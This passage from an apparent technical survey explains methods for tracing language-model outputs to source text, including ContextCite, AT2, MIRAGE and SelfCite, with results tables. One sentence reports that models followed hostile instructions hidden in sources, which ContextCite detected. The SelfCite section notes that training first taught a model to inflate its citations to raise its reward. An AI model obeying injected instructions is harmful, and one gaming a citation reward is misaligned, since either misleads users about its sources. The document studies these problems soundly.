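This procedure misses evidence that appears in two passages, since either can replace the other. It also fails if the generator has memorised the answer. The team therefore trained a separate classifier on the examples the procedure found and on passages that people had marked in the Natural Questions dataset. The classifier took the question, one passage and the correct answer as input, and it labelled all the passages in the training data. The team checked a sample of Natural Questions passages that contained the answer's words,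 and judged 95% of the classifier's positive labels and 96% of its negative labels correct.

Removing a passage shows whether a model needed it to get the answer right, which word overlap can't show. However, the removals test the earlier generator, not the one that learns from the labels. The classifier also learned from human judgements of support and had to generalise to passages whose removal had changed nothing. Its labels are probably best treated as good estimates of support.

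The side task improved results on all five datasets, by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 0.6 on TriviaQA, 1.4 on FaVIQ (a fact-checking dataset), 0.3 on FEVER and 1.0 on Wizard of Wikipedia (a dialogue dataset). The examples from removing passages contributed only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the three datasets where the team tried leaving those examples out.

The training also seems to have changed which passages the generator attends to. On FaVIQ, the team compared models trained with and without the side task on 192 claims where they gave different verdicts and attended most to different passages. The model with the side task attended to the more relevant passage in 43% of these cases, and the ordinary model did in 14%. In the rest, the two passages were equally relevant or equally irrelevant. The result is modest because the 192 claims are a small and unusual part of a set of 4,260, and the researchers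 judged relevance themselves. Across the dataset, the side task hardly changed how often the highest attention went to a passage outside the search engine's top ten (45.8% against 44.8%).

As in the 2021 summariser, the evidence labels affect the text only through training. Once the model is trained, one could reverse every evidence prediction, or delete the second decoder, without changing a word of the answer. Asai and colleagues suggest that the predictions can help people understand the model's behaviour, but the model could label a passage irrelevant and still answer from it.

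### Training attention on marked evidence

Attention weights do affect the output, so another option is to train them to match the evidence labels. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) tried this with a classifier in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. The classifier reads a full trial report and decides whether a treatment, compared with an alternative, significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Doctors wrote and answered 10,137 such questions about 2,419 reports and marked the text that supported each answer. The reports average about 4,200 tokens, and only a few snippets of each are relevant to a given question.

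The relevant snippet depends on the question, so the best model's attention takes the question into account. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and $i$, $c$ and $o$ are vectors for the treatment (the "intervention"), the comparator and the outcome, the attention weights are the softmax of the scores

$$s_t = v \cdot \tanh(W[h_t; i; c; o])$$

where $v$ and $W$ are learned and the square brackets join the vectors end to end. The team first trained the attention to pick out the marked tokens. They then trained the whole classifier on the answers alone, with that attention as its starting point.

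| Model | F1 on the answers | Attention on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.440 | – |
| Attention that ignores the question | 0.508 | 4.7% |
| The same, pretrained on evidence | 0.505 | 12.9% |
| Attention that uses the question | 0.505 | 5.9% |
| The same, pretrained on evidence | 0.520 | 12.5% |
| Neural network given only the marked evidence | 0.739 | – |

Pretraining more than doubled the share of attention on the evidence, but more than 85% still went elsewhere, and the answers improved by 1.5 points at most. The attention weights distinguished evidence from other text best during pretraining, and did so much less well once the classifier started learning to answer. Keeping the pretrained attention fixed worked badly, so the weights that matched the doctors' marks evidently weren't the most useful ones for this network.

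Here the attention weights are also the pointer. Changing them directly changes the weighted sum from which the classifier computes its answer, but the answer may stay the same, as Jain and Wallace showed with their alternative weights.

In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this route matters in transformers that answer questions about images. They penalised attention that fell outside a marked region of the image containing the evidence. The penalty applied to attention averaged across the heads of one layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, and only when the model had answered correctly. The penalty raised average scores on 11 benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. When the team placed the target regions at random, the models did worse than with no penalty.

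They then interfered with the evidence on 1,000 new examples.

| Change | Accuracy without attention training | Accuracy with attention training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Cover the marked region | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Cover another region of the same size and shape | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Remove attention to the marked region in the trained layer | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Remove the same amount of attention to other regions | 77.6 | 80.5 |

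Covering the marked region reduced the trained model's accuracy to about what it achieved from the question alone (12.5%), so the model needed that part of the image. But when Hu and colleagues removed only the trained layer's attention to the region, the model still got 74.4% right, so most of the information must have reached the answer through other layers. Attention training made the model more dependent on the evidence, but the weights it trained were only a small part of how the model used it. Hu and colleagues also caution against treating that layer as a complete account of the model's reasoning.

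Learning to Focus on Evidence, a method for spoken questions, has no loss on the attention weights. In *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model to take a spoken question and ten passages and write out only the passages containing the evidence. They used the ordinary next-token loss, and the attention became sharper as a by-product. In use, the model doesn't write anything; the system averages its attention to each passage over the heads and a range of layers, puts tags around passages above a threshold, and gives all the passages to a second model, which answers the question.

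Training raised the F1 score for finding evidence from 43.5 to 80.0 on spoken versions of questions from the Stanford dataset. The system took 238 milliseconds, compared with at least 405 for transcribing the question and ranking the passages with another model.

The answers improved much less. Across four answering models and three datasets, tags from the trained attention gave between 0.3 and 2.0 more exactly correct answers per hundred than tags from the untrained attention. In this system, one model's attention supplies the tags and another model writes the answer. The answering model can read every passage and may partly ignore the tags, but they still affect its answers. On the Stanford questions, poor tags from the untrained model lowered GPT-4o Audio's score from 88.5 with no tags to 86.9.

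### Selecting passages before writing

A stronger approach gives the writing model only the selected passages. Ghoshal, Einolghozati and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences*, using the forum threads and human relevance marks in *AnswerSumm*. Their model goes through the answers one at a time and extracts the sentences relevant to the question. In a second pass, it writes the summary from the question and those sentences alone.

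They also offered a theoretical argument for the design. Let $X$ be the thread, $Q$ the question, $R$ the relevant sentences and $Y$ the summary, and assume that the summary depends on the thread only through $R$. The lowest average loss that a model can reach by reading the whole thread is then higher than the lowest loss it can reach with the question and the correct relevant sentences, by

$$H(R \mid X, Q) - H(R \mid X, Q, Y)$$

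where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the amount that seeing the summary would help someone identify the relevant sentences. If the relevant sentence is always the first one, the difference is zero. If someone picks one of 20 sentences at random and the summary repeats it, a model that reads the thread has to guess which one, and the difference is $\log 20$, or about 3.

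However, a selector would have to make the same guess. The theorem shows that being told the right sentences helps, but not that a system that must find them itself will do better than one that reads everything. Whether it does depends on how well the selector learns from the human marks.

Ghoshal and colleagues report a 20% improvement in an automatic score for factual consistency. But they scored their summaries against the selected sentences and the ordinary model's summaries against the whole thread, so the two scores aren't really comparable. The human ratings are more informative, and the table shows how often people rated each system better or worse than a BART model that read the whole thread.

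| System | Factual consistency, better / worse | Relevance, better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| One BART model selects and writes | 53% / 28% | 19% / 45% |
| The same selector with a separate BART writer | 53% / 26% | 32% / 32% |
| RoBERTa selector with a BART writer | 41% / 59% | 23% / 49% |

Two of the systems were usually at least as factually consistent as ordinary BART, though the first often wrote less relevant summaries. The third used a different encoder-only model to select the sentences and was usually less consistent than ordinary BART, even though the model that wrote its summaries was just as restricted. But its automatic consistency score was far better than ordinary BART's.

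In these systems, changing the pointer changes what the writer reads. The writer receives only the selected sentences, as plain text, so hidden states can't carry in information from the rest of the thread. The summary could still stay the same if the new sentences had the same meaning or the writer didn't use them.

Some systems that select first don't impose this restriction. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) selects short spans from several documents, groups the spans that belong in the same sentence, and then writes the text, citing each group for the sentence based on it. In the version that people rated, Google's Gemini does this from instructions and a few examples. Its input for the writing step includes the full text of each document up to the last highlight, with the selected spans highlighted.

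In long answers to questions, annotators found that the cited spans fully supported 94.4% of the model's sentences, compared with 87.6% for a version of Gemini that cited whole documents. In summaries of news articles, the model scored 79.9% and Gemini 89.3%. Some decline is to be expected, because it is harder to fully support a sentence with a short span than with a whole document. Annotators judged that about 42% of the 109 sentences without full support were partially supported. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or the one next to it, which suggests that the model was also using text around its highlights.

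A fine-tuned version, based on a much smaller model, gives the writer only the selected spans, the sentences already written, and the question if there is one. An entailment model classified 64.4% of its summary sentences and 52.7% of its answer sentences as supported by the spans. The version that people rated scored 72.8% and 89.3% on the same measure. The difference in model size makes it hard to isolate the effect of the restriction, but the restriction clearly wasn't enough to ensure that the spans supported what the model wrote.

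### Errors that a filter leaves

If a filter removes the crucial sentence, the writer can't use it at all, whereas a model that only gives the sentence little attention can still make some use of it. Lehman and colleagues also built classifiers that first selected sentences from a trial report and then answered from those alone. Their best neural version had an F1 score of 0.417, below the 0.440 of the network that read the whole report without attention. A network that received the evidence marked by doctors scored 0.739, so the filter would have worked well with a better selector.

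The balance also depends on the questions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares answers from a full context with answers from a few passages found by word matching. On questions from HotpotQA, which often need facts from more than one article, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 score of 0.733 with the full context and 0.590 with the retrieved passages. Two other models also did better with the full context. On artificial examples that buried the evidence in a long text, all three models did better with the shorter input.

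The writer can misstate the evidence even when the selection is perfect. In one thread about keeping mice out of a house, people recommended storing food in plastic containers and sealing cracks with silicone. BART summarized this as advice to cover the holes with plastic. A selector could reasonably keep both pieces of advice, and a writer given only those two sentences could still mix them up. The pointer would then correctly identify the sentences behind a false statement.

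A filter also doesn't remove what the generating model memorised in training. A model that receives a passage about German politics with no mention of the capital can still write "Berlin". Asai and colleagues looked for this in an ordinary Fusion-in-Decoder model on Natural Questions. When the model was wrong, more than 5% of its answers didn't appear in any of the retrieved passages. When it was right, 99.5% of its answers did appear there, though some of those could still have come from memory. The model was also more likely to give a wrong answer from memory when the passages lacked good evidence. If the filter selects the wrong passage, the model can therefore answer from memory and cite a passage that didn't contribute to the answer.

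Memory can affect the selector as well. A selector that has read the whole source might arrive at an answer from memory and then choose a passage that mentions it. The writer would depend entirely on that passage, but the system as a whole would have chosen its evidence to fit the answer.

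## Finding the passage a model used by removing text or reweighting attention

Researchers can find out which text a model used by removing parts of the source and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to write the same output. Unlike training a model to find supporting text, this requires no evidence labels, and it works on models that weren't trained to cite sources.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the text a model used, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports what the model wrote. BART, for example, generated mistaken advice to cover mouse holes with plastic. Corroborative attribution should find no support for that advice, but contributive attribution should find the sentence about plastic containers.

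### Removing random sets of sentences

ContextCite starts with a response the model has already written and splits the source into $d$ sentences. It then makes shortened versions of the source, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and records which sentences each version keeps as a list $v$ of ones and zeros. For each version, the model reads the shortened source, the question and the original response, and ContextCite records the probability $f(v)$ that the model gives to that response, without having it write a new one.

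The last step is to fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the list:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The left side, called the *logit*, puts the probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear formula better. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes the scores of unimportant sentences to exactly zero.

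Suppose the source is "The ferry leaves on Tuesday. No ferry runs on Monday. Tickets cost nine pounds." Someone asks when the ferry leaves, and the model answers "Tuesday". Keeping or removing each sentence gives eight versions of the source, but they produce only four different results because the third sentence doesn't affect the answer.

| Sentences kept from the first two | Probability of "Tuesday" | Logit |
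|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 3 |
| Only the first | 0.88 | 2 |
| Only the second | 0.27 | −1 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −2 |

Keeping the first sentence adds 4 to the logit and keeping the second adds 1, so the scores are 4, 1 and 0, and $b$ is −2. LASSO would make the first two scores slightly smaller.

To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the text before it. It reuses the same shortened sources for every statement, so after running them once, it can explain further statements with very little additional compute.

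In tests on news summaries and questions, only a few source sentences usually had much effect on a statement, so 32 shortened versions of the source are enough, even for one source of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs. The explanation still takes about 32 times as much compute as the response, although the runs can all be done in parallel.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite's scores on sources with hostile instructions hidden in them. When the model followed those instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part of the source more than 95% of the time.

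### Measuring how well the scores predict removals

For ordinary text, the usual test is the *linear datamodelling score*, or LDS. It takes new random versions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of the same source, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences it keeps, and compares the predictions with the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_{j,i}\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

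Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the versions in the same order and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Three versions of the ferry notice keep sentences 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. The sentences' scores are 4, 1 and 0, so adding the scores of the kept sentences gives predictions of 5, 4 and 1. The measured probabilities are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.27, which are in the same order, so the LDS is 1. Swapping the first two scores would reverse the order of the last two predictions and lower the LDS to 0.5.

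In Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.97 on questions about Wikipedia articles, 0.87 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on news summaries, all with Llama 3 8B. AttriBoT, a fast approximation to removing one passage at a time, scored 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85.

But LDS tests almost exactly what ContextCite trains its scores to do. Another common measure is how much the log-probability of the response drops when only the highest-ranked passage is removed, which favours methods like AttriBoT. With Qwen 3 8B on the Wikipedia questions, removing the passage AttriBoT ranked highest produced a drop of 99.8, compared with 61.7 for ContextCite, although ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS. Trinh and colleagues warn that each measure favours methods that use the same kind of removal as the measure itself, much as Ju and colleagues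 found for classifiers.

The ContextCite paper also tested plain attention, scoring each sentence by its total attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers. This method did almost as well as ContextCite with Llama 3 8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

One possible reason is that averaging gives every head the same influence, whatever its role. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a method called AT2, which learns one coefficient for each head. The score of sentence $i$ is

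$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the output, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on sentence 1 and 0.1 on sentence 2, while another puts 0.1 on sentence 1 and 0.7 on sentence 2. Averaging the two heads gives sentence 2 a slightly higher score, 0.40 to 0.35. If we instead multiply the first head's attention by a coefficient of 1 and the second's by 0.1, then add them, sentence 1 scores higher, 0.61 to 0.17.

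For each of 2,000 training examples, the team removed random parts of the source 32 times, then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores correlated as well as possible with the measured logits. The coefficients started out equal, which is the same as plain averaging, so any improvement comes from reweighting the heads. The coefficients stay fixed after training, so a new response needs no removals.

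| Method | One-off cost | Cost of explaining a new response |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | None | Reading the attention weights |
| ContextCite | None | At least 32 runs of the model |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than half a run |

The one-off cost equals the cost of explaining 2,000 responses with ContextCite.

AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, in tests on news summaries and three sets of questions. It performed about as well as ContextCite with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself. Using AT2's scores to discard irrelevant passages from HotpotQA questions also improved the answers more than using scores from ContextCite with 32 removals.

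One test question is about the length of an American football player's shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-mini lists the player's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attends to those three numbers in the source, while average attention is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

These results are evidence against rejecting attention altogether. A fixed set of coefficients applied to attention weights can predict the effect of removing text from new documents, which would be unlikely if the weights had little to do with what a model relies on. Plain averaging of the weights obscures this relationship.

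The 2019 warnings still apply to a raw heat map. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes heads that attend strongly to a relevant word, but translations didn't become more accurate when 99% of those heads' attention was forced onto it. Other heads attend to the same words and may already serve the same function. Someone looking at such a head's heat map would overestimate its importance, but AT2 can learn to give the head little weight.

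AT2 is a trained predictor that takes attention as its input, and its accuracy comes from training on the measured effects of removing text. It resembles the source pointer of the 2021 summariser, which was also trained but used word overlap as its training target. Some later systems use the effects of removing text as a reward when training a model to cite.

Even with good coefficients, attention doesn't capture how two passages jointly affect the output. It also reflects all the words the model might produce next. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although only one of them appears in the output.

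### Attention for short spans

A reader may want the source of a single figure rather than a whole sentence. In the answer "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", the model writes "one" before it writes "2012", so its attention at that step may not identify the 2012 report.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) solve this with grammar in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. For each output token, they average the attention heads of one layer near the middle of the model and keep the two source tokens with the most attention. A parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, then finds the verb that governs the token and the words that belong with that verb. For "one", the verb is "earned", and the parser leaves out "two million dollars" and "2013" because they belong to the other half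 of the sentence. The evidence for "one" then includes the source tokens found for "company", "earned" and "2012".

The team compared the chosen passages with human labels on QuoteSum, a set of questions with several passages each. They also removed the chosen passage and measured the drop in the span's log-probability, using answers written by Qwen2 7B.

| Method | Agreement with human labels | Drop after removal |
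|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | 0.81 |
| Qwen2's attention | 79.4% | 4.08 |
| Qwen2's attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 |
| Llama 2's attention with grammar | 94.0% | 6.18 |
| Similarity of Qwen2's internal vectors | 80.4% | 5.85 |
| Qwen2's gradients | 71.3% | 5.70 |
| Passage with the largest drop | – | 6.41 |

Gradients matched human labels less often than plain attention did, but they were better at finding passages that affected the model's output. The comparison is rough because the two columns use different answers, but it is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human labels.

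In the fourth row of the table, Llama 2's attention explained Qwen2's answers as well as Qwen2's own attention did. This is odd for a method meant to reveal how a model wrote its answer. Ding and colleagues present it as flexibility, since it lets them explain closed models' output. The result also suggests that the method largely matches the answer to similar text, and that the matching passage is usually the one the model used. That seems likely here, because the benchmark's spans mostly repeat the source word for word. A model that paraphrases or answers from memory would be a harder test.

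The method is fast, at least. With grammar it took 54 milliseconds per span on QuoteSum, compared with almost three seconds for gradients.

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 submission on OpenReview, uses the attention of a single head to find citations. To choose the head, the researchers had a model answer 200 questions about long documents and matched each clause of the answers to the source sentence closest in meaning. A head scores well if its most-attended token falls in that sentence, and loses points if it concentrates on one sentence when no source sentence is close in meaning to the clause. To cite a source, the system adds up the chosen head's attention on each source sentence, and it cites nothing if the attention is too spread out.

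The method's citation F1 was between 82.7 and 86.4 on four models. Matching clauses to source sentences by meaning scored between 65.8 and 68.2, so the attention head must provide information beyond similarity of meaning. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with those read from its attention. Averaging the ten best heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower than using only the best one (81.2 against 82.7).

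The submission's title calls these citations faithful, but the experiments measure only whether the cited sentences support the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers didn't remove any sentences to see whether the answer changed. The procedure also selects the attention head by how well it points to text that resembles the answer. The draft may be unfinished, since its limitations section discusses an unrelated project on merging models.

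### Comparing the model with and without its source

A citation can mislead if the model didn't need the source at all. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address this with a method called MIRAGE, which first looks for the words that depend on the source. At each step $t$ of the answer, it compares the next-token probabilities with the source, $P_t$, and without it, $Q_t$:

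$$m_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\log\frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 with a passage about Germany and 0.95 without it. If we treat all other words as one alternative, $m_t$ is only 0.01. If the probability without the passage were 0.10, $m_t$ would be 2.2. MIRAGE selects tokens whose $m_t$ is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. This threshold is relative, so at least one token will usually pass even in an answer that hardly depends on the source.

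For each selected token, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have preferred without the source. It then uses gradients to measure how strongly each source token influences the gap between the two tokens' probabilities, and cites the documents that contain the most influential source tokens. This second step is the gradient method in the table above.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements of whether a passage supported the answer 83.4% of the time, and 86.7% after the team tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2%, but it needed machine translation into English. Compared with asking models to cite their sources as they wrote, MIRAGE raised citation F1 on longer English answers from 30.6 to 45.6 for one model and from 26.0 to 27.6 for another.

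These scores again measure support, and one of the paper's examples shows why that is a problem. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The retrieved document explains that the code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. The model itself and the entailment model both cited that document, while MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct. They are right about support, but the claim may well have come from a misreading of the document, in which case a method for finding what the model used should have cited it.

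### What removal can miss

Removal has trouble with repetition, as in Asai and colleagues' procedure for labelling passages. Suppose the second sentence of the ferry notice repeats the first, so that the logit is 3 if either is present and −2 if both are removed. Removing one at a time doesn't change the logit, so both score zero. ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both, and without the LASSO penalty it gives each a score of 2.5. But with five copies, removing a sentence changes the logit only when the other four are also missing, and its score falls to about 0.3. On average, only one in 32 random versions would lack all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few removals to calculate the LDS for the individual response, which would reveal some of these failures. MIRAGE has the opposite problem and may cite every document that repeats a fact.

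A model's own earlier text can also hide the effect of the source. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can calculate the age from the first sentence. Removing the source then barely affects the second sentence, even though the birth year came from the source.

A model's memory of its training documents has a similar effect. Trinh and colleagues trained three models on documents about cybersecurity and compared how four attribution methods ranked source passages before and after the training. Each question came with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models hadn't seen. Agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores were also no better than chance at telling the familiar passages from the new ones.

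Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure because the passages still contain the knowledge needed to answer. But the trained model may rely on those passages less, in which case the scores should change. The harder problem, as in the Berlin example, is that a passage can score low either because the model ignored it or because the model used it but could have done without it.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes John the one who visits San Francisco. Bastings and Filippova's concern about damaged text also applies to a document with half its sentences missing at random. AT2 hides text from the model's attention instead of deleting it, but models don't normally process text hidden this way either.

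Removing one piece at a time changes the source less, but it needs a separate run for each piece. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all these effects together. They gradually reduce each token's influence and approximate the output with a Taylor series around the full prompt. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama 3.2 1B. However, it still estimates the effects of removing one piece at a time, which is the kind of removal that handles repetition worst.

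A high LDS doesn't rule out a distorted result, because LDS tests the scores on more documents with random gaps. The scores could predict the model's behaviour on those documents very well and still be wrong about which sentences mattered when the model read the whole text.

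## Language models trained to cite sentences

A language model can also cite its sources within its answer. FiD-Ex did this for short answers in 2020, and in 2024 LongCite extended it to long answers about long documents. After each statement, the model writes the numbers of the source sentences that support it.

The LongCite team took their training examples from other models instead of human annotators. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of commercial models that found the relevant passages for each answer and then picked out the supporting sentences. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 45,000 of these examples produced LongCite-8B.

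The accompanying test, LongBench-Cite, covers question answering and summarisation with long sources, and GPT-4o grades how well the citations support the answers. *Citation recall* measures how fully the cited text supports each statement, *citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant, and *citation F1* combines them. If a statement cites two passages, one that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

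LongCite learns its citations as ordinary tokens, with no separate pointer loss. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, brought one back. They give each retrieved document a citation token whose vector $c_i$ is the average of the document's word vectors. When the model is about to cite, a learned layer turns its final hidden state into a vector $z_t$, and the probability of citing document $i$ is

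$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot z_t)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j \cdot z_t)}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy on the correct document, much as in the 2021 summariser. But here the prediction becomes part of the text, so the model can use it when generating later sentences, and another loss term trains the model to attend to it. On ALCE, a benchmark in which models cite retrieved passages by number, the method raised average citation F1 from 32.8 to 53.2 compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Replacing the document-based vectors with ordinary ones lowered F1 by 26% on average. Yu and colleagues didn't remove the pointer loss by itself, so its contribution is unclear.

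### A reward for citing what the model used

SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B and improves its citations without any new evidence labels. Suppose the model has written a statement $r$ from a source $C$ and cited a set of sentences $E$. The system asks how much less likely the model would be to write $r$ without the cited sentences, and how likely it would be to write $r$ with nothing else:

$$\text{Drop}(E) = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

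$$\text{Hold}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

Here $C \setminus E$ is the source without the cited sentences. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the input throughout. The reward is the sum of the two scores. The full-source term $\log p(r \mid C)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

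The reward therefore compares the cited sentences with everything the model left uncited, and it takes only two runs of the model to compute.

The ferry notice from the previous section had three sentences: the ferry leaves on Tuesday, no ferry runs on Monday, and tickets cost nine pounds. When given the whole notice, the model gave the answer "Tuesday" a probability of 0.95. The table uses the same probabilities as before.

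| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability with only the others | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.26 | −0.08 | 1.18 |
| Monday | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.08 | −1.26 | −1.18 |
| Tuesday and Monday | 0.95 | 0.12 | 2.07 | 0 | 2.07 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.12 | 2.07 | 0 | 2.07 |

The reward is much higher for citing the Tuesday sentence than for citing the Monday one, as it should be. But it is higher still for citing both, even though the Tuesday sentence answers the question by itself, and adding the ticket price doesn't lower the reward. The reward doesn't discourage long citations, so the system needs separate limits on length.

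Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In *best-of-N selection*, the model proposes ten lists of citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and the system keeps the list with the highest reward. It discards lists that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite only one sentence. The wording of the answer doesn't change.

Selecting citations slows every answer, so the team also trained the model to write the better citations directly, without removing any text when it answers. For 2,000 documents and questions, they paired the model's original response with the same response using the selected citations. They used SimPO, a method of *preference training* that makes the preferred version of each pair more probable relative to the other.

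| System | Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-N selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With preference training, then selection | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 | 88.8 |

The full gain is 5.3 points. Preference training left the correctness of the answers almost unchanged, at 69.8 compared with 69.6. ContextCite's lower score isn't directly comparable with SelfCite's, because ContextCite explained answers from a different version of Llama and has to score every sentence from scratch, whereas SelfCite chooses among a few lists proposed by a trained model.

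On the HotpotQA part of the test, the team kept the proposed lists fixed and changed only how the system chose among them.

| Choice | Citation F1 on HotpotQA | Tokens per citation, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Drop only | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Hold only | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Drop and hold | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Drop and hold, limit of 256 tokens | 66.4 | 84.5 |

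Each half of the reward helps, and using both helps more. With the tighter limit, the citations are about as long as the originals and the gain falls from 4.7 points to 2.3. Longer citations could therefore explain some of the gain, though the limit also rules out the best citations for some statements.

The missing length penalty had a much larger effect on preference training. At first the model just learned to cite more, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its starting score. The team fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the citations in the rejected responses until they cited as many sentences as the preferred ones, which raised F1 to 71.5. Even with this correction, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lowered F1 to 64.4 and made the citations more than twice as long as the original ones.

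### Use as the training signal, support as the test

SelfCite's reward depends on how the source affects the model's own probabilities. It would therefore change if a different model or a person had written the sentence, unlike evidence labels based on word overlap or human judgement. Chuang and colleagues say they want citations to identify the text a model used, not just text that supports the statement.

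However, they evaluate the result by having GPT-4o judge how well the cited sentences support each statement. The higher scores suggest that, on these tasks, the sentences that make a model more likely to write a statement are mostly the ones that support it. The scores don't show that the trained model reports its use of the source more accurately than LongCite-8B did. One could test this on new documents by removing the sentences each model cites and comparing the effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

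Like other removal methods, the reward measures little effect from a passage when the model already knows the answer. In the earlier Berlin example, the passage raised the probability of the right answer only from 0.95 to 0.98, so the reward for citing it is 0.03. If the probability had risen from 0.10 to 0.98, the reward would be 2.28. SelfCite uses the reward only to rank the proposed lists, so the reader could see the same citation in both cases. Displaying the size of the reward would at least warn the reader of possible post-rationalisation.

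Later systems put other goals into the reward. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find and correct its own citation errors, rewarding accurate corrections and good answers. The 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 by up to 18% in citation F1 on ALCE. *REFACT* (2026) has the model restate facts from the source while it reasons, and rewards reasoning in which those facts are enough to produce the answer. The citation then comes before the answer and can influence it.

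### How much text to cite

LongCite and SelfCite cite individual sentences, which seems to suit readers who want to check a claim quickly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentence-level citation also works well for the models. They divided each English source in LongBench-Cite into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to cite chunks. The models received the full text every time, and only the numbering changed. Larger chunks also mean more cited text, so the team compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

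The 16 comparisons covered four models and four amounts of cited text. In 12 of them, the best chunk size was four or eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. In all 16, the best size scored higher in citation F1 than the smallest size available, by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%.

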